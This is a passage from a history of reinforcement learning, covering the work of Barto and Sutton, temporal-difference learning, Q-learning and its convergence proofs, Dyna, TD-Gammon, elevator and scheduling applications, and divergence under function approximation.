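Pathfinder's probabilities came from a specialist, but other researchers wanted machines that improved by acting and seeing what happened. They started from a theory about the brain. A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist with the US Air Force, proposed that every neuron seeks something like pleasure and avoids something like pain. In the late 1970s Andrew Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, as a postdoctoral researcher to find out whether the idea had merit.

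According to Barto, Klopf's neurons would adjust their connections by the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated in 1911 for whole animals. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does.

### Reward and error

Barto and a graduate student, Richard Sutton, searched the early AI literature for trial-and-error learning and were surprised to find very little. Many programs that were said to learn this way actually used what is now called supervised learning, in which a program receives the right answer for every training example and adjusts itself to reduce the difference between that answer and its own.

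A program that learns from reward receives only a score. Suppose a steering program turns the wheel 5 degrees to the left. If a teacher supplies 8 degrees as the right answer, the program can calculate that it should have turned 3 degrees further. If it receives a score of 6 out of 10 instead, it has to try other angles to find out whether any of them score higher. Whoever gives the score doesn't need to know the right angle.

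Even the pioneers confused learning by trial and error with learning from correct answers. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff compared their learning rule to a boss looking for a better worker by trial and error, although the rule needs the right answer for every example. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated reward learning in a neural network in 1954, but their next paper was about classifying patterns, which does not require reward. Barto thinks this confusion is one reason trial-and-error learning faded from AI. Researchers were also moving to symbolic AI, where trial and error was considered a "weak method".

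Trial and error is a form of search, a method AI researchers knew well. The law of effect adds memory, because the animal associates a successful response with the situation in which it worked and searches less next time.

### Balancing a pole

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) applied trial-and-error learning to balancing a pole hinged to a simulated cart on a short track. The program pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force fifty times a second. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track. Failure could come hundreds of pushes after the mistake that caused it, so the program had to work out which pushes were responsible. This is called the credit assignment problem.

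The program divides the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into 162 regions. One component, now called the actor, stores a preference for left or right in each region and chooses with some randomness. The other component, the critic, stores a prediction V of future reward for each region, where failure counts as −1 and everything else as 0. After a move from region s to region s' with reward r, the critic computes

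δ = r + γ V(s') − V(s)

If δ is positive, the result is better than predicted, so the critic raises its prediction for s and the actor strengthens its preference for the push it has just made. If δ is negative, the critic lowers its prediction and the actor weakens its preference. Both also make smaller corrections for regions and pushes from slightly earlier.

Suppose the pole is leaning badly in a region with V = −0.8, and a push brings it to a region with V = −0.3. With γ = 0.95, δ is 0 − 0.285 + 0.8, or about 0.5. Because δ is positive, the actor learns that the push was good, even though no outside signal arrived.

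Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, reported in 1985 that the program typically failed about 70 times before it balanced the pole for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes. They also tested whether it helped to begin with an easier task. On a 2-metre track, the program failed more than 250 times on average before it succeeded. When it learned on a 4.8-metre track first and moved to 2 metres in stages, it failed 82 times in all. Starting with a light pole did not help it learn to balance one ten times heavier. It failed 68 times with the light pole and another 20 after the switch, compared with 86 when it started with the heavy one.

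The program therefore solved the credit assignment problem in this case, though people had chosen the 162 regions for it. Nobody had yet explained why the method worked.

### Temporal differences

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) studied the critic's rule apart from the larger system, as a method of prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance on Monday that it will rain on Saturday, and a 75% chance on Tuesday. A supervised method waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the weather. A temporal-difference (TD) method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available.

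Let Pₜ be the prediction at time t and w the adjustable weights that produce it. The last "prediction" is the actual outcome. The rule, called TD(λ), changes the weights at each step by

Δwₜ = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ

where the sum runs over all times k from the start up to t. The step size α sets how fast the program learns. The gradient ∇Pₖ shows how each weight affects the prediction made at time k. In a table with one weight per state, it simply picks out the state visited at that time.

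The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back a correction reaches. A prediction made k steps before the latest one is corrected λᵏ times as much. With λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes. With λ = 1, all earlier predictions change equally, and the successive differences add up to the gap between each prediction and the final outcome. TD(1) therefore makes the same total changes as supervised learning, but it makes them step by step and does not have to store the whole sequence.

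Sutton tested the rule on a random walk over seven positions, A to G. The walk starts in the middle, at D, moves left or right with equal probability, and stops at A or G. The task is to predict the chance of ending at G. Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.2, and the first walk goes straight from D through E and F to G:

| λ | New value of D | New value of E | New value of F |
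|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| True chance | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

With a low λ, the outcome of a walk takes longer to affect the estimates for earlier states, while a high λ lets a chance result from one walk distort the estimate for D. In Sutton's experiment, with 100 training sets of ten walks each, λ = 1 gave the worst predictions. A λ of about 0.3 did best when the program went through each set once, and λ = 0 did best when it repeated the same set until its predictions settled.

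Sutton used a board game to explain why a guess can be a better target than the real outcome. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches that position from a new one, then wins by luck. A supervised method rates the new position as good because the player won, while a TD method rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

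This reasoning depends on the state containing everything relevant to the future. Sutton acknowledged that the TD method would draw the wrong conclusion if the bad position always led to a win when the player had reached it from the new one.

Sutton also proved that, with a small enough step size, TD(0)'s predictions converge in expected value to the correct ones, provided the states' descriptions are linearly independent, as they are in a table. This was the first such proof for a TD method. Ian Witten had sketched a proof in 1977 for a similar method that predicted costs in a Markov decision process, but Sutton thought Witten's theorem was probably false.

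### Bellman and Dreyfus in a company library

Chris Watkins made the connection to dynamic programming central. He had left Cambridge after failing to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of child development, and was working on expert systems at the Philips research laboratories in Surrey. In 1987 Philips sent him to a machine learning workshop in California. Watkins recalls interrupting a speaker to ask about animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including the one on pole-balancing.

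Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home. He compared the algorithm to a newly risen island because it had no visible connection to any existing theory. He found the framework he was looking for in the company library, in *Applied Dynamic Programming*, the 1962 book by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, but its methods required complete knowledge of the decision process. Watkins asked what a small animal could learn if it experienced such a process from the inside, one state at a time.

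Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), describes reinforcement learning as controlling a Markov decision process by "incremental dynamic programming". Barto was the external examiner. Later that year, *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, used this framework to explain the pole-balancer.

Dynamic programming uses known probabilities to compute the expected reward and the expected value of the next state. The critic doesn't have the probabilities, so it adds the reward it actually received to γ times its estimate for the state it reached. The difference between that sum and the old estimate is δ.

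The worn-machine example from the first section shows why this works. If the critic's values are already correct, at 77.1 for Good and 64.4 for Worn, a period in which the Good machine stays Good gives δ = 10 + 0.9 × 77.1 − 77.1, or about 2.3. A period in which it wears out gives about −9.2. The machine stays Good four times as often as it wears out, so the errors average to zero and the estimate doesn't change on average.

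The actor also had a counterpart in policy iteration, a method used by operations researchers. Policy iteration computes the values of the current policy, uses them to improve the policy, and repeats. The pole-balancer worked similarly but changed the policy and the values at the same time.

### Q-learning

Watkins's framework led to a family of algorithms, the simplest of which had no separate actor. For each pair of a state and an action, Watkins stored a value Q(s,a), which represents the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action is the one with the highest Q, so the learner can choose it without knowing where each action leads. If it stored only the values of states, it would need to know that as well.

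After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s', the learner updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over b of Q(s',b) − Q(s,a) ]

The term r + γ max Q(s',b) is the target, and α is the fraction of the distance to the target that the estimate moves. Suppose the owner of the machine knows none of its rewards or probabilities, starts with every Q at zero, and uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9:

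| Experience | Reward | Best Q in the next state | Target | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the Good machine, and it stays Good | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Run the Good machine, and it becomes Worn | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Repair the Worn machine | −5 | 7.5 | 1.75 | 0.875 |

After three periods, repair has a positive value even though its immediate reward was −5, because it led to a state the owner had already learned to value. The owner learned this without estimating how often the machine wears out.

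Because the rule uses a maximum, the owner can learn about the best policy while following another one. This matters because an owner who always takes the action with the higher estimate can get stuck with the worse action. Suppose the machine wears out again and the owner tries running it. The new estimate for running is 0.5 × (4 + 0.9 × 0.875), or about 2.4, which is higher than the 0.875 for repair. From then on this owner never repairs the machine. The estimate for running climbs towards its true value under that policy, 40, while the estimate for repair stays at 0.875, although its true value is 64.4.

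### What the convergence proofs assume

Watkins's thesis only sketched a proof that Q-learning finds the right values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, which means that the estimates settle on the right values in essentially every run. The two of them supplied a full proof. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, made three main assumptions:

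- The learner tries every action in every state again and again, without end.
- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The values are in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action.

The example above shows what happens without the first condition. The second is necessary because the targets are noisy, so with a fixed step size the estimates would never stop jumping. Even if the owner's estimates were all correct, one period of wear would produce an error of −9.2, and a step size of 0.5 would lower the estimate for running a Good machine from 77.1 to 72.5.

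The statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro had solved this problem in 1951, when they founded the theory of stochastic approximation. Suppose a doctor wants to find the dose to which half of all patients respond. The doctor can raise the dose after each patient who does not respond and lower it after each one who does, in steps that shrink over time. The steps must add up to infinity, or the dose might never get from a bad first guess to the right level. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the random errors die out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

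Q-learning fits this pattern. Its target is the correct value given the current estimates, plus random noise that averages to zero. Once the noise has averaged out, the largest error shrinks repeatedly by a factor of γ, as in value iteration.

Watkins and Dayan's proof relied on a construction specific to Q-learning, an artificial decision process built from the learner's recorded experience. In *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh proved a general stochastic approximation theorem that covered both Q-learning and TD(λ). Tsitsiklis's *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994) weakened the conditions further, allowing, for example, several processors to update the table with slightly outdated information. Dayan had extended Sutton's result for TD learning to every λ, and he and Sejnowski then proved that a slightly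 modified version converges with probability 1.

These theorems gave reinforcement learning a secure mathematical basis, but they guarantee the right answer only after unlimited experience and do not cover how to explore well. Watkins, who still uses Q-learning on a grid of 250,000 squares in his teaching, says that "reinforcement learning only provides half an algorithm" and that the other half is controlling exploration. If the values start too low, the learner keeps to roundabout paths that it happened to find early, while values that start too high make it explore almost everything, which takes far too long in a large problem.

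The table was an equally serious restriction, because a large problem has too many states to list in a table. Researchers were already replacing tables with neural networks and other adjustable formulas, but they had no guarantee that the values would converge.

### Learning and planning with the same rule

Q-learning uses each experience once and then discards it, which is wasteful when real experience is hard to get. Sutton proposed a remedy called Dyna in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna program records what each action did in each state as a model of the world. Between real steps, it picks states and actions, looks up the likely result in the model, and applies its ordinary learning rule as if the step had really happened. AI researchers normally treated planning and learning as separate subjects, but Dyna does both with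 the same calculation, using imagined experience for planning and real experience for learning.

Sutton tried it on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. Without imagined steps, the program learned only the last step before the goal on its first trip, and about one more step on each later trip. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, it had learned most of the route by the end of the second trip and generally followed the shortest path by the fourth.

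A model can also be out of date. When Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, a version of Dyna based on the actor and critic failed to find the new route in the remaining 2,000 steps. Versions based on Q-learning found it after about 800 steps. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path in place, only one version found the shortcut. That version added a bonus to the reward for each action, proportional to the square root of the time since it had last tried that action. The bonus also made the program keep checking things that had not changed. Sutton noted that all these tests used small problems with tables.

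In 1995 Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh published a full account of real-time dynamic programming, which combined the same ideas with heuristic search, one of the oldest subjects in AI. A heuristic search program estimates how far each state is from the goal, for example by using the straight-line distance on a map. In 1990 Richard Korf described a search method that revises these estimates as it moves. If the estimate for the current state is 5, each move has length 1, and the neighbouring states have estimates of 6 and 8, the program raises the current estimate to 7, the sum of 1 and 6, and moves to the neighbour with the estimate of 6.

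This is a Bellman update for problems in which each action has only one possible outcome. Real-time dynamic programming extends it to actions with uncertain outcomes by averaging over the states each action might lead to. Like ordinary dynamic programming, it needs a model of the problem, but it updates only the states that the program meets while acting. If the first estimates never exceed the true costs, and the program repeatedly restarts from the same set of states, it finds an optimal policy for every state that such a policy can reach from them, though it may never visit many of the others.

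In one test, a simulated racing car could reach about 9,100 states, but only about 600 mattered for driving well from the starting line. Real-time dynamic programming learned to drive the track with about half as many updates as full sweeps through all the states needed. The heuristic estimates that AI researchers had long used to guide search became first guesses at a value function.

### Werbos and the control engineers

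Paul Werbos had reached similar ideas earlier, from control theory. In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, he dates his first design with a critic to his 1971 PhD proposal. His 1977 article, which called such algorithms "heuristic dynamic programming", was the first that Barto, Sutton and Watkins knew of to suggest them in the context of dynamic programming.

An ordinary adaptive controller acts to reduce the gap between the system's next state and the desired one. This can be short-sighted, because a ship that is exactly on course but turning away may be worse off than one that is slightly off course and turning back. In Werbos's design, a critic learns to estimate the long-run cost of such combinations of heading and turn, and the controller minimises that estimate.

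Werbos's controller also improved differently from the pole-balancer's actor. The actor tried random pushes and kept those that worked. Werbos used a model of the system to calculate how a small change in each control would affect the critic's estimate, and adjusted the controls accordingly. This method requires a model, but it gives the direction in which to change each control, which a reward alone does not.

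By 1991 reinforcement learning researchers were presenting their work directly to control engineers. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991), a paper for the American Control Conference, explained the three adjectives in its title. Optimal control maximises some overall measure of performance, whereas most controllers follow a path set in advance. The designer of a walking robot, for example, may be unable to specify how each limb should move but can easily ask for forward motion without falls. An adaptive controller adjusts to a system whose behaviour is not fully known. A direct controller learns what to do without first estimating a model of the system.

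Most existing methods for adaptive optimal control were indirect. They estimated a model from experience and solved it again at every step, which takes a great deal of computation for large problems. Q-learning works without a model and changes one number per step. The paper's title was therefore accurate for Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, and a proof supported it. For the continuous, nonlinear systems that interested most control engineers, the only evidence in the paper was encouraging simulations. The paper also acknowledged that controllers that follow a set path were more reliable in many applications. Sutton's results with Dyna weaken the case for purely direct methods, since a learned model reduced the real experience needed.

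Control engineers accepted the connection. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, cite the 1991 paper as an example of the strong ties that researchers identified in those years. They also describe an older version of the exploration problem. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller of an uncertain system must both probe the system to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable. He added that too much of either interferes with the other.

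Stability remained the main difference between the fields. An early rule for adaptive autopilots, devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, made some systems unstable, and engineers spent much of the next two decades developing methods with proofs of stability. A reinforcement learner improves by making mistakes, which is acceptable in a simulated cart but not in an aircraft. In 1998 Werbos concluded that none of the established ways of training a critic, including his own, met his standard of guaranteed stability, even for linear systems without noise.

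## Reinforcement learning on large problems, 1992 to 2000

When a problem has too many states for a table, function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, that can estimate the value of any state using a few thousand adjustable numbers. The convergence proofs did not extend to neural networks, but Gerald Tesauro of IBM used temporal-difference learning to train one to play backgammon, and the resulting program was one of the best players in the world.

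### TD-Gammon

Backgammon players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the far end of the board. The first player to take all their checkers off wins, and wins double if the opponent has not taken any off. Each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so looking just three turns ahead means examining tens of millions of positions. A strong program therefore has to evaluate positions well.

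Tesauro's program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a successor that learned by playing against itself.

In its simplest form, the network's inputs are the numbers of White and Black checkers at each location. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Four output units do the same with the hidden layer's results to estimate the chances of a single or double win for White or Black.

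The program rates the position that each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best rating for the side whose turn it is. TD(λ) then adjusts the weights to bring earlier ratings closer to the new one. Tesauro used λ = 0.7 at first.

The weights started out random, so the first games consisted of random moves and lasted hundreds or even thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 in a normal game. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, admitted that he had expected nothing useful from this experiment except a baseline. The table shows how often various players beat Gammontool, which was typical of the commercial programs of the time:

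| Player | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Network before training | about 1% |
| Human beginner | about 40% |
| Network trained on expert positions | 59.4% |
| Network trained by self-play, raw inputs | 66.2% |
| Network trained by self-play, with hand-made inputs | 73% |
| Human expert | about 75% |

Although the self-play network with raw inputs started with no knowledge of strategy, it beat the network trained on more than 15,000 expert positions by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games, and it matched Neurogammon. It had 40 hidden units and needed 200,000 training games, which took two weeks on a workstation. Tesauro suggested that a network that imitates experts gets into complicated positions it can't handle, while one that learns from its own games at least learns to handle the positions its style leads to.

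Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs, which describe things that matter to experts, such as the chance of being hit. The best of these networks had 80 hidden units and trained for more than 300,000 games. TD-Gammon's strongest versions thus combined self-play with human knowledge. They played three series of games against leading players:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net loss in points | Loss per game |
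|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

Forty games are too few to show which of two strong players is better in a game with dice, so experts also checked individual moves with rollouts. In a rollout, a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games this way. He concluded that the program evaluated complex positions far better than he did but made technical errors in simpler ones.

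TD-Gammon also changed how people played backgammon. For about 30 years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved a checker to a valuable point where the opponent could easily hit it. A safer move with one of the rear checkers did better in TD-Gammon's rollouts, and by 1995 nearly all tournament players had switched to it.

The program's ratings were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while a good move and a slightly worse one typically differ by about a hundredth. It still chose good moves because the positions a player can reach with one roll are similar, so the network makes nearly the same error on each. If the true values of two moves are 0.30 and 0.28 and the network rates them 0.41 and 0.39, it picks the better one.

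### Learning from a tiny fraction of positions

One sweep of value iteration would have to update all of backgammon's roughly 10²⁰ positions. 300,000 games of normal length contain about 16 million positions, or one in every six trillion of the total.

Self-play limits the updates to positions that come up in games, and most possible positions almost never do. Each update also uses only the dice roll that occurred instead of all 21 possible rolls, so luck has to average out over many updates. If the ratings were stored in a table, this would require many visits to the same position. A network uses the same weights to rate every position, so a correction for one position also changes the ratings of similar ones, and the program can learn about positions it has never seen.

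Backgammon suited this approach. A program that always picks the move it rates highest can end up repeating the same few games, as researchers had found with checkers and Go. The dice forced TD-Gammon into new positions. The dice and the rule that pieces only move forwards unless hit also ensured that even random games ended and produced a result to learn from.

These advantages made it hard to tell how much temporal-difference learning had contributed. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a similar network with a much simpler method, hill-climbing. They started with a "champion" whose weights were all zero, and created a challenger by adding small random changes to those weights. The two played pairs of games, with the same dice rolls in both games but the order of play reversed. If the challenger won at least three games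 out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later challengers had to win five out of six, and then seven out of eight.

After 100,000 rounds the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong program that Tesauro had made public. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%. They believed it played about as well as Tesauro's 1992 networks with raw inputs, and concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped but was not essential. They thought self-play against an equally strong opponent and the nature of backgammon mattered more. While the two sides' checkers can still hit each other, each player's chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%, so a network can learn something from nearly every move.

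Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval for the first time. The network with 20 hidden units, the same number as in Pollack and Blair's, won 56% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60%. On the rating scale for human players, the gap between 56% and Pollack and Blair's 40–45% is about as large as the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

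Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41%. The weights stayed so small that the network behaved like a linear formula, which gives a checker on a given point the same value wherever the other checkers are. Pubeval also used linear formulas, so hill-climbing had apparently learned nothing more complex. Hill-climbing's success shows that backgammon is unusually easy to learn through self-play, but temporal-difference learning clearly added a great deal. Pollack and Blair were right that researchers should test a new method against the simplest one that might work.

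### Dispatching elevators

Operations researchers had rules of thumb for their own large decision problems, and reinforcement learning could be tested against them. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto simulated a ten-storey building with four elevator cars during the afternoon rush, when most people are going down to the lobby. There are about 10²² states even if the state includes only which buttons people have pressed and the rough position and direction of each car.

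Each car had its own Q-learning program, which mostly decided whether to stop at the next floor or pass it. Crites and Barto ruled out some poor choices in advance, such as stopping for passengers at a floor where another car had already stopped. They trained all the programs to minimise the same quantity, the sum of squared waiting times, which penalises long waits heavily. Waits of 2 and 8 seconds have the same average as waits of 4 and 6, but their average square is 34 instead of 26.

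The time between decisions varied, so the discount had to depend on elapsed time. A cost t seconds in the future counted e^(−0.01t) times as much as an immediate one, or about 55% as much after a minute. A neural network with 47 inputs and 20 hidden units estimated the Q-values.

The table compares the results for downward traffic with those of three existing methods. SECTOR divides the building into zones, as many real systems did. FIM and ESA search for the best way to serve the passengers already waiting and repeat the search after every event.

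| Method | Average wait (seconds) | Average squared wait | Wait plus travel (seconds) | Waits over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECTOR | 21.4 | 674 | 47.7 | 1.12% |
| FIM | 16.0 | 359 | 47.9 | 0.11% |
| ESA | 15.1 | 338 | 47.1 | 0.25% |
| Q-learning, one network per car | 14.7 | 313 | 41.7 | 0.07% |

The improvement over SECTOR was large, but waiting times were only slightly shorter than under ESA, which had the advantage of using the number of people waiting on each floor, information a real elevator system does not have. When Crites and Barto added some upward passengers, Q-learning still had the shortest average wait, at 16.9 seconds against 17.9 for FIM. However, 1.4% of its passengers waited more than a minute, compared with 0.5% under FIM. Manufacturers kept their own methods secret, so nobody could say how these methods compared with the best commercial systems.

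Each learner trained for 60,000 simulated hours, or almost seven years, which took four days on a workstation. Crites and Barto (1998), in *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that this much training was necessary. The cars began by choosing almost at random and gradually relied more on their estimates. When this change took 950 simulated hours, the average squared wait was 581. When it took 15,000 hours, the figure was 361, still worse than ESA. Q-learning pulled ahead only when the change took 30,000 hours.

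### A simulator or a probability model

People who know a system well enough to simulate it may still lack the probabilities P(s'|s,a) that dynamic programming needs. To write an elevator simulator, a programmer only has to describe the parts. In the one Crites and Barto used, a car takes 1.45 seconds to pass a floor and 7.19 seconds to make a stop, and passengers arrive at random at a given average rate. The program draws random arrivals, moves the cars and outputs one possible next state.

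Finding the probability of each next state would mean adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of events that lead to it. Even if those events included only whether anyone presses the "down" button on each of the nine upper floors before a car's next decision, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes, and their probabilities would depend on how long the car takes. Engineers tried dynamic programming on elevators in 1977, but they had to limit the building to two cars and eight floors and assume that any number of people could fit in a car. Most of the work went into building the table of probabilities.

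TD learning and Q-learning need only samples, so a simulator is enough. This made them attractive for queues, factories and communication networks, where people can often describe each part but not work out the probabilities for the whole system.

### Space shuttles and mobile phones

NASA had to schedule the installation and testing of cargo for several space shuttle missions at once. A typical problem had several hundred tasks that competed for technicians, inspectors and equipment. *Scheduling and Rescheduling with Iterative Repair* (Zweben, Davis and colleagues, 1992) described a program that started with a complete but flawed schedule and repaired it step by step. The program found the earliest conflict, such as two tasks that needed the same technician, and either moved a task or assigned it to a different group of staff. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepted a change that increased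 the number of conflicts, with a probability that fell over time. The Kennedy Space Center used the program regularly.

Zhang and Dietterich (1995), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Job-shop Scheduling*, kept the same repairs but used TD(λ) to learn which repair to choose. Each state was a draft schedule, and a neural network estimated how good a finished schedule the repairs could produce from it. Each repair carried a small penalty, and the final reward depended on the schedule's length.

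Because some problems need longer schedules than others, Zhang and Dietterich divided the final schedule's length by a measure of the starting schedule's overload. The reward was the negative of this ratio. Suppose there are four technicians, and the starting schedule lasts ten days but needs eight technicians on five of them. Those five days count double, which brings the total to 15. A final schedule of 15 days then earns a reward of −1, and one of 18 days earns −1.2. The program trained on small problems and then did better than NASA's method on larger ones. People still supplied the possible repairs and the measurements of each schedule that the network received.

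In a mobile phone system, two distant areas, or cells, can use the same radio channel at the same time, but neighbouring cells cannot. Suppose three cells lie in a row and there are two channels. If calls in the two outer cells share a channel, the other channel is free for the middle cell. If each outer call takes a different channel, the system has to block a new call in the middle cell.

Singh and Bertsekas (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Channel Allocation in Cellular Telephone Systems*, treated channel allocation as a dynamic programming problem too large to solve exactly. They learned values for a simulated network of 49 cells using a linear formula, with inputs such as the number of channels available in each cell. The resulting policy blocked fewer calls than both the rule phone companies commonly used and the best rule Singh and Bertsekas could find in the literature.

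### Estimates that grow without limit

These successes had no theory behind them, and function approximation sometimes failed badly. Crites and Barto reported that their network's weights could grow without limit if the step size was too large. When they replaced the network with a linear formula, they had to cut the step size a thousandfold to keep it stable, and the formula then performed extremely poorly.

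In 1995 Justin Boyan and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University showed that such failures also occur on very simple problems. In one test, an agent had to cross an empty square to reach a corner. Value iteration with a table solves this easily, but the estimates diverged when Boyan and Moore fitted a quadratic function to the values after each sweep.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave a two-state example of how this happens. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The formula rates the first state at w and the second at 2w, so w = 0 would be exactly right. Suppose that w starts at 1 and γ is 0.9. Both states lead to the second state, which is rated 2, so the target for both is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The formula can't rate both states at 1.8, and the closest fit, by least squares, is w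 = 1.08. Each further sweep multiplies w by 1.08 again, so w reaches about 2,200 after 100 sweeps.

In 1995 Leemon Baird, then at the US Air Force Academy, published an example in which the formula could represent any set of values exactly, so a poor fit could not be the cause. The version now common in textbooks has seven states, all of which lead to state 7, and every reward is zero. The formula has eight weights. It rates states 1 to 6 at 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ is the state's own weight, and state 7 at w₇ + 2w₈.

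Suppose all the weights start at 1 except w₇, which starts at 10. The ratings are then 3 for the first six states and 12 for state 7. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The first six ratings are too low by 8.88, and the seventh is too high by 0.12. If the program corrects all seven ratings at once with a step size of 0.01, the first six corrections together raise the shared weight w₈ by 0.53, while the correction for state 7 lowers it by only 0.002. Because w₈ counts twice in state 7's rating, that rating rises from 12 to 13.06 when it should fall. The targets rise with it, and after 100 sweeps state 7 has a rating of about 295, although its true value is zero.

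The estimates diverge because the program updates all the states equally often. In the process, every state, including state 7, leads to state 7. A learner that followed the process would correct its estimate for state 7 at nearly every step, and that estimate would fall. Divergence of this kind is a problem for Q-learning in particular, because it learns about the best policy while following a different one, which may visit different states.

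Baird proposed adjusting the rating of the next state as well as the current one, to reduce the error in the Bellman equation directly. This method is more stable but often slow, and it needs two independent samples of the next state when outcomes are random. In 1996 Sutton solved Boyan and Moore's test problems by learning along simulated trajectories. But he also switched to a different kind of formula, which divides the states into many overlapping regions, so his results don't show which change mattered more.

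### What Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved

In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD(λ) converges with probability 1 if it meets these conditions:

- The policy stays the same, and the process keeps returning to every state.
- The updates follow the states in the order in which the process visits them.
- The formula is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, and no feature is redundant.
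- The step sizes shrink as Robbins and Monro required.

The condition on the order of updates removes the fault in the two examples. In the two-state problem, looking one step ahead replaces ratings of w and 2w with 2w and 2w. If both states count equally, the typical size of the ratings (their root mean square) rises from 1.58w to 2w, and a discount of 0.9 lowers it only to 1.8w. If each state instead counts in proportion to how often the process visits it, looking one step ahead cannot increase the typical size, because over a long run the next states are the same states, in the same proportions, as the current ones. The discount then shrinks any error, as it does with a table.

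The theorem also limits how far the result can be from the truth. A linear formula usually can't match the true values exactly, so even the best choice of weights leaves some error. Measured in the same way, with each state weighted by how often the process visits it, the errors satisfy

error of TD(λ) ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × error of the best fit

This result has a short proof for λ = 0. The best fit, with error e*, comes from fitting the formula to the true values. TD's solution, with error e, comes from fitting it to targets one step ahead, which differ from the true values by at most γe. The two fits therefore differ by at most γe, so e ≤ e* + γe, which gives e ≤ e*/(1 − γ).

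With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 for λ = 0, 3.7 for λ = 0.7 and 1 for λ = 1. The bound is lowest for λ = 1, but it describes the result after unlimited experience. With limited experience, chance results affect estimates more when λ = 1, and this setting did worst in Sutton's random-walk experiment.

The theorem did not cover TD-Gammon, which used a nonlinear network and changed its policy as it learned. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave an example in which TD learning with a nonlinear formula diverges even with a fixed policy and updates made at the states the process visits. Tesauro's networks had always stabilized in practice, but no theorem guaranteed that they would.

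### Neuro-dynamic programming

In 1996 Tsitsiklis and his MIT colleague Dimitri Bertsekas published *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, which presented these methods to operations researchers and control engineers. "Neuro" referred to neural networks, but the book covered any formula for approximating values.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis wanted to solve optimisation problems that an engineer could describe but that were too large for exact dynamic programming. They usually assumed that a model or simulator was available and that the policy would be computed before it was used. Many AI researchers were more interested in an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings at first and has to learn while acting in them. Sutton and Barto also wanted to understand how animals learn, which was not one of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's aims.

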